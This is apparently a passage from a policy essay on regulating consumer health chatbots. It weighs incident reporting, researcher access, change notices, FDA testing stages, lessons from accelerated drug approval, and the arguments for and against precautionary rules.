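| Incident reporting | Low to moderate | Easily | Cases of harm, and a rate if companies also report use | A plausible risk |
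| Researcher access to the consumer product | Low to moderate | Easily | Audits of the system people actually use | Signs that outside tests can't reproduce the product |
| Notice of model changes | Low | Easily | A record of which findings may be out of date | Signs that updates change the advice |
| Independent testing before release | Moderate to high | With some difficulty, once companies have built products around the test | Comparable scores | A test that detects dangerous advice reliably |
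| Conditional approval with required trials | High | With difficulty, once people depend on the product | Patient outcomes, if the trials finish | Good reason to expect a benefit, and a trial that is feasible |
| Withdrawal | Potentially very high for users | Easily in technical terms, but users may have lost help in the meantime | Little, because use stops | Strong evidence of serious harm, or a repeatable fault that could kill quickly |

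Requiring every chatbot to display "not for diagnosis" can backfire, because companies can point to the notice as proof that they never intended a medical use. A more useful label would describe the testing, for example "nobody has tested the current version on emergencies". Companies would then have a reason to arrange a test.

Incident reporting needs more than a complaint form, because a user who waits at home with a heart attack may not survive to file one, and the family may never see the chat. Regulators could also require companies to have outside physicians read a random sample of health conversations, with names removed. If they read 3,000 and found dangerous reassurance in 30, the estimated rate would be 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 1.4%, and it would be based on real users' questions. At five minutes a conversation, the reading would take 250 hours, a trivial expense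 for a company of OpenAI's size.

This would largely solve the problem of using NOHARM's percentage for the whole population, but it wouldn't show how many people followed the advice. Privacy is a difficulty because people tell chatbots things they haven't told their families, and removing a name doesn't always hide who wrote a message. An independent body could read the messages on the company's premises and publish only totals.

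Pu and colleagues want outsiders to have access to an API that reproduces the consumer product, so they can test it without seeing anyone's conversations. Without one, they warn, society would leave companies to assess their own consumer health AI. Regulators can require such access before anyone has proved harm. Europe's Digital Services Act, which gives approved researchers access to some data held by very large online platforms, is a partial precedent.

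Researchers given access could invent patients with linked medical records and months of earlier chats, then check whether that history makes the advice better or worse. Companies might reasonably worry that competitors would use this access to copy their models, so regulators would have to approve users and limit the number of requests.

A rule requiring notice of model changes would cost little, but companies could easily satisfy it with notices too vague to be useful. OpenAI already publishes release notes, but a line such as "improved health responses" would not help anyone decide whether to repeat an audit. A better rule would require companies to give notice of any change that affects health advice and to keep the old version available to testers for a few months. Device law has a related tool, the predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future changes and how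 it will test them, and the FDA approves the plan in advance.

Makers of medical tools also need notice, since many of them build on another company's model. Covington reports that the FDA is asking how device makers could detect and respond to changes in such models, perhaps through contracts or technical controls. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency for device makers to cite in their applications, though a developer could choose not to file if the information was embarrassing.

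### Who should test, and what counts as a pass

The FDA's discussion paper proposes testing products in a way modeled on how doctors qualify. A product would first face benchmarks, which resemble exams, and then go through what the paper calls clinical confirmation. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the options for this second step, including running the tool silently in a clinic, having actors play patients, and following real patients over time. The evaluation would cover the "final user-facing device", not the model alone (discussion paper, quoted in RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

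The plan is good in outline. It would avoid the mismatch in the dispute over ChatGPT Health, where the replication tested models through the API. The second stage also matters because exam scores did not predict how well the Oxford volunteers would do.

The amount of testing would depend on risk, which the FDA proposes to judge by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong answer could be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports considering both. A chatbot that only gives information would rank low on independence. But someone alone at night may follow its advice without asking anyone else, so its lack of formal authority offers little protection.

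Nobody has decided what result would count as a pass. Lenz argues that the FDA should first work out how manufacturers should set acceptance criteria for a product whose answers vary. A regulator can require a drug dose calculator to give the right number every time. For triage, it has to choose how many unnecessary emergency visits are acceptable to avoid one missed emergency, which is partly a value judgement.

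People also disagree about who should evaluate these tools. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The groups have an interest in avoiding liability, but they are mostly right about faults in the tools themselves, because a hospital can't inspect a model's training or stop an update. Hospitals still have to check how their own staff use the tools, which developers can't easily see.

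In *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, Liu proposes certification that becomes stricter as risk rises, independent safety evaluation, and public reporting after release. Developers should probably pay for the safety tests without choosing the testers or seeing the cases beforehand. Small companies would find this harder to afford than OpenAI would, so a regulator that wants competition might have to subsidise their tests.

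### What accelerated drug approval suggests

The FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a generative AI device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. It has taken a similar approach to some drugs since 1992. Under accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate outcome, such as tumour shrinkage, if the surrogate is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit.

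Accelerated approval brought HIV drugs to patients who would have died waiting for longer trials. But the trials meant to confirm that drugs work have often run late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of the 278 applications given accelerated approval still had incomplete confirmatory trials. Of those, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, had spent more than $18 billion over four years on drugs with overdue trials.

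Confirmatory trials have also often failed to show a clinical benefit. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024, *JAMA*) examined 46 approved uses of cancer drugs with more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 (43%). Yet the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, often based on another surrogate measure.

Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, shows how long a mistake can last. The FDA approved it in 2011 because it appeared to reduce births before 37 weeks. In 2019, results from a larger trial showed that it did not help, and the FDA proposed withdrawing it in 2020. The company contested this, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

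Surrogate measures would be weaker for chatbots. Test errors seem to predict harm poorly, so most audit scores would not meet the standard of being reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The decisions volunteers make when using the chatbot might come closer to meeting it.

Drugs also stay the same during a trial, but the model in the Kenyan trial was outdated before the results came out. A regulator could require shorter trials that begin before approval, and accept smaller tests of whether the old results still apply to each new version. If an update made people's decisions worse in a smaller test, the company would have to run a new trial or return to the earlier version.

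A trial big enough to detect effects on hospital admissions and deaths would be hard for a clinic to run, but it would need only a small fraction of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI could offer a new triage feature to a random half of those who agree to take part. The hard part would be linking their chats to hospital records, with consent, and following up people who stop using the app.

A drug company has to accept the FDA's conditions because it can't sell the drug without approval. Consumer chatbots are already on sale, often free, without any approval. Regulators would need something else to offer, and the right to make a medical claim could work well. A company could advertise its chatbot as a triage tool for two years while a trial runs, and would automatically lose that right if the results were late or poor. Germany has a similar arrangement for prescription health apps. An app can be listed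 for public insurance coverage while its maker gathers evidence, normally for a year, and is usually removed if the maker doesn't produce it.

Automatic expiry matters because it puts the burden on the company. With Makena, the burden fell on the FDA, which took more than three years to remove the drug after the trial failed. In December 2022, Congress responded to such delays by allowing the FDA to require that confirmatory trials start before approval and by speeding up withdrawal.

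In the US, the FDA's TEMPO pilot already lets companies gather real-world data without first getting the usual authorisation, MedTech Dive reports. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice. Lenz doubts that the FDA's device centre will go much further, because in her firm's experience it has been reluctant to let later data make up for early uncertainty.

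### The case for precaution and the case against

People who favour precaution argue that the evidence will not mature by itself. Drug companies run large trials mainly because US law has required proof of effectiveness since 1962. No comparable law requires chatbot companies to find out what happens to their users, and a company that looked for injuries might only create evidence for a lawsuit. Meanwhile, people are acting on AI health advice. In a West Health-Gallup survey cited by Klaus and MacCarthy, 14% said it had led them to skip a visit to a health care provider in the previous 30 days. Some of those visits were surely unnecessary, but nobody knows how many.

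David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, when people don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is hard. Chatbots are probably partway there, since companies can still change a model's behaviour overnight, but millions of people are already used to asking chatbots about their symptoms.

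The main argument against acting early is that a rule can keep a bad measurement in use long after its flaws are known. If a regulator had required in March 2026 that chatbots choose the emergency department for 95% of emergencies, using the four-letter scale from the ChatGPT Health test, companies could have passed by sending nearly everyone to hospital, even though ChatGPT Health was already too cautious in many non-urgent cases. The rule would also have penalised advice to be seen the same day, because the scale had no letter for it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues' work on free-text answers exposed that problem only months later, and amending a regulation can take years.

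This is a strong argument against writing a particular score into law, but a much weaker one against rules on access, reporting and notice, which don't require anyone to decide in advance what good advice looks like. If regulators do nothing, companies' own benchmarks become the standard by default. OpenAI can revise HealthBench faster than a government could revise a regulation, but it can also choose the version that favours its products.

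Critics also warn that restrictions could deprive people of useful help. Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because acting and failing to act both carry risks. A ban might protect one person from bad advice about asthma but keep another from learning that a headache needs urgent care, and caution alone is no basis for deciding which matters more. The Chamber of Commerce similarly warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. It represents companies that would have to comply, but patients without a doctor also have an interest in avoiding such delays.

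The European Commission's 2000 version of the precautionary principle calls for measures in proportion to the risk. Regulators should weigh the disadvantages of acting and of not acting, and must review measures as new data arrive. They may also decide who must produce the missing evidence. A rule on that model would at first leave users' access unchanged, but it would set a date for the next decision and require the company to collect data.

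Some faults justify faster action. If testers can repeatedly get a chatbot to recommend water for young babies, a regulator with authority over the product shouldn't wait for a trial or a count of injuries. The possible harm far outweighs any downside of blocking that one answer, so the threshold rule that clinicians can use requires only moderate confidence. The regulator's order to block it could cover only infant feeding and end when independent testers can no longer reproduce the fault with new wordings.

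In the US, the legal power for such an order is uncertain while the FDA does not in practice regulate general chatbots. The health secretary does have a little-noticed power over clinicians' tools. According to the FDA's guidance on decision support, the secretary can bring excluded software back under device law, after a public comment period, by finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Because the standard is likely harm, the secretary would not have to wait for a count of injured patients, but would need better evidence than an error rate from a few invented cases.
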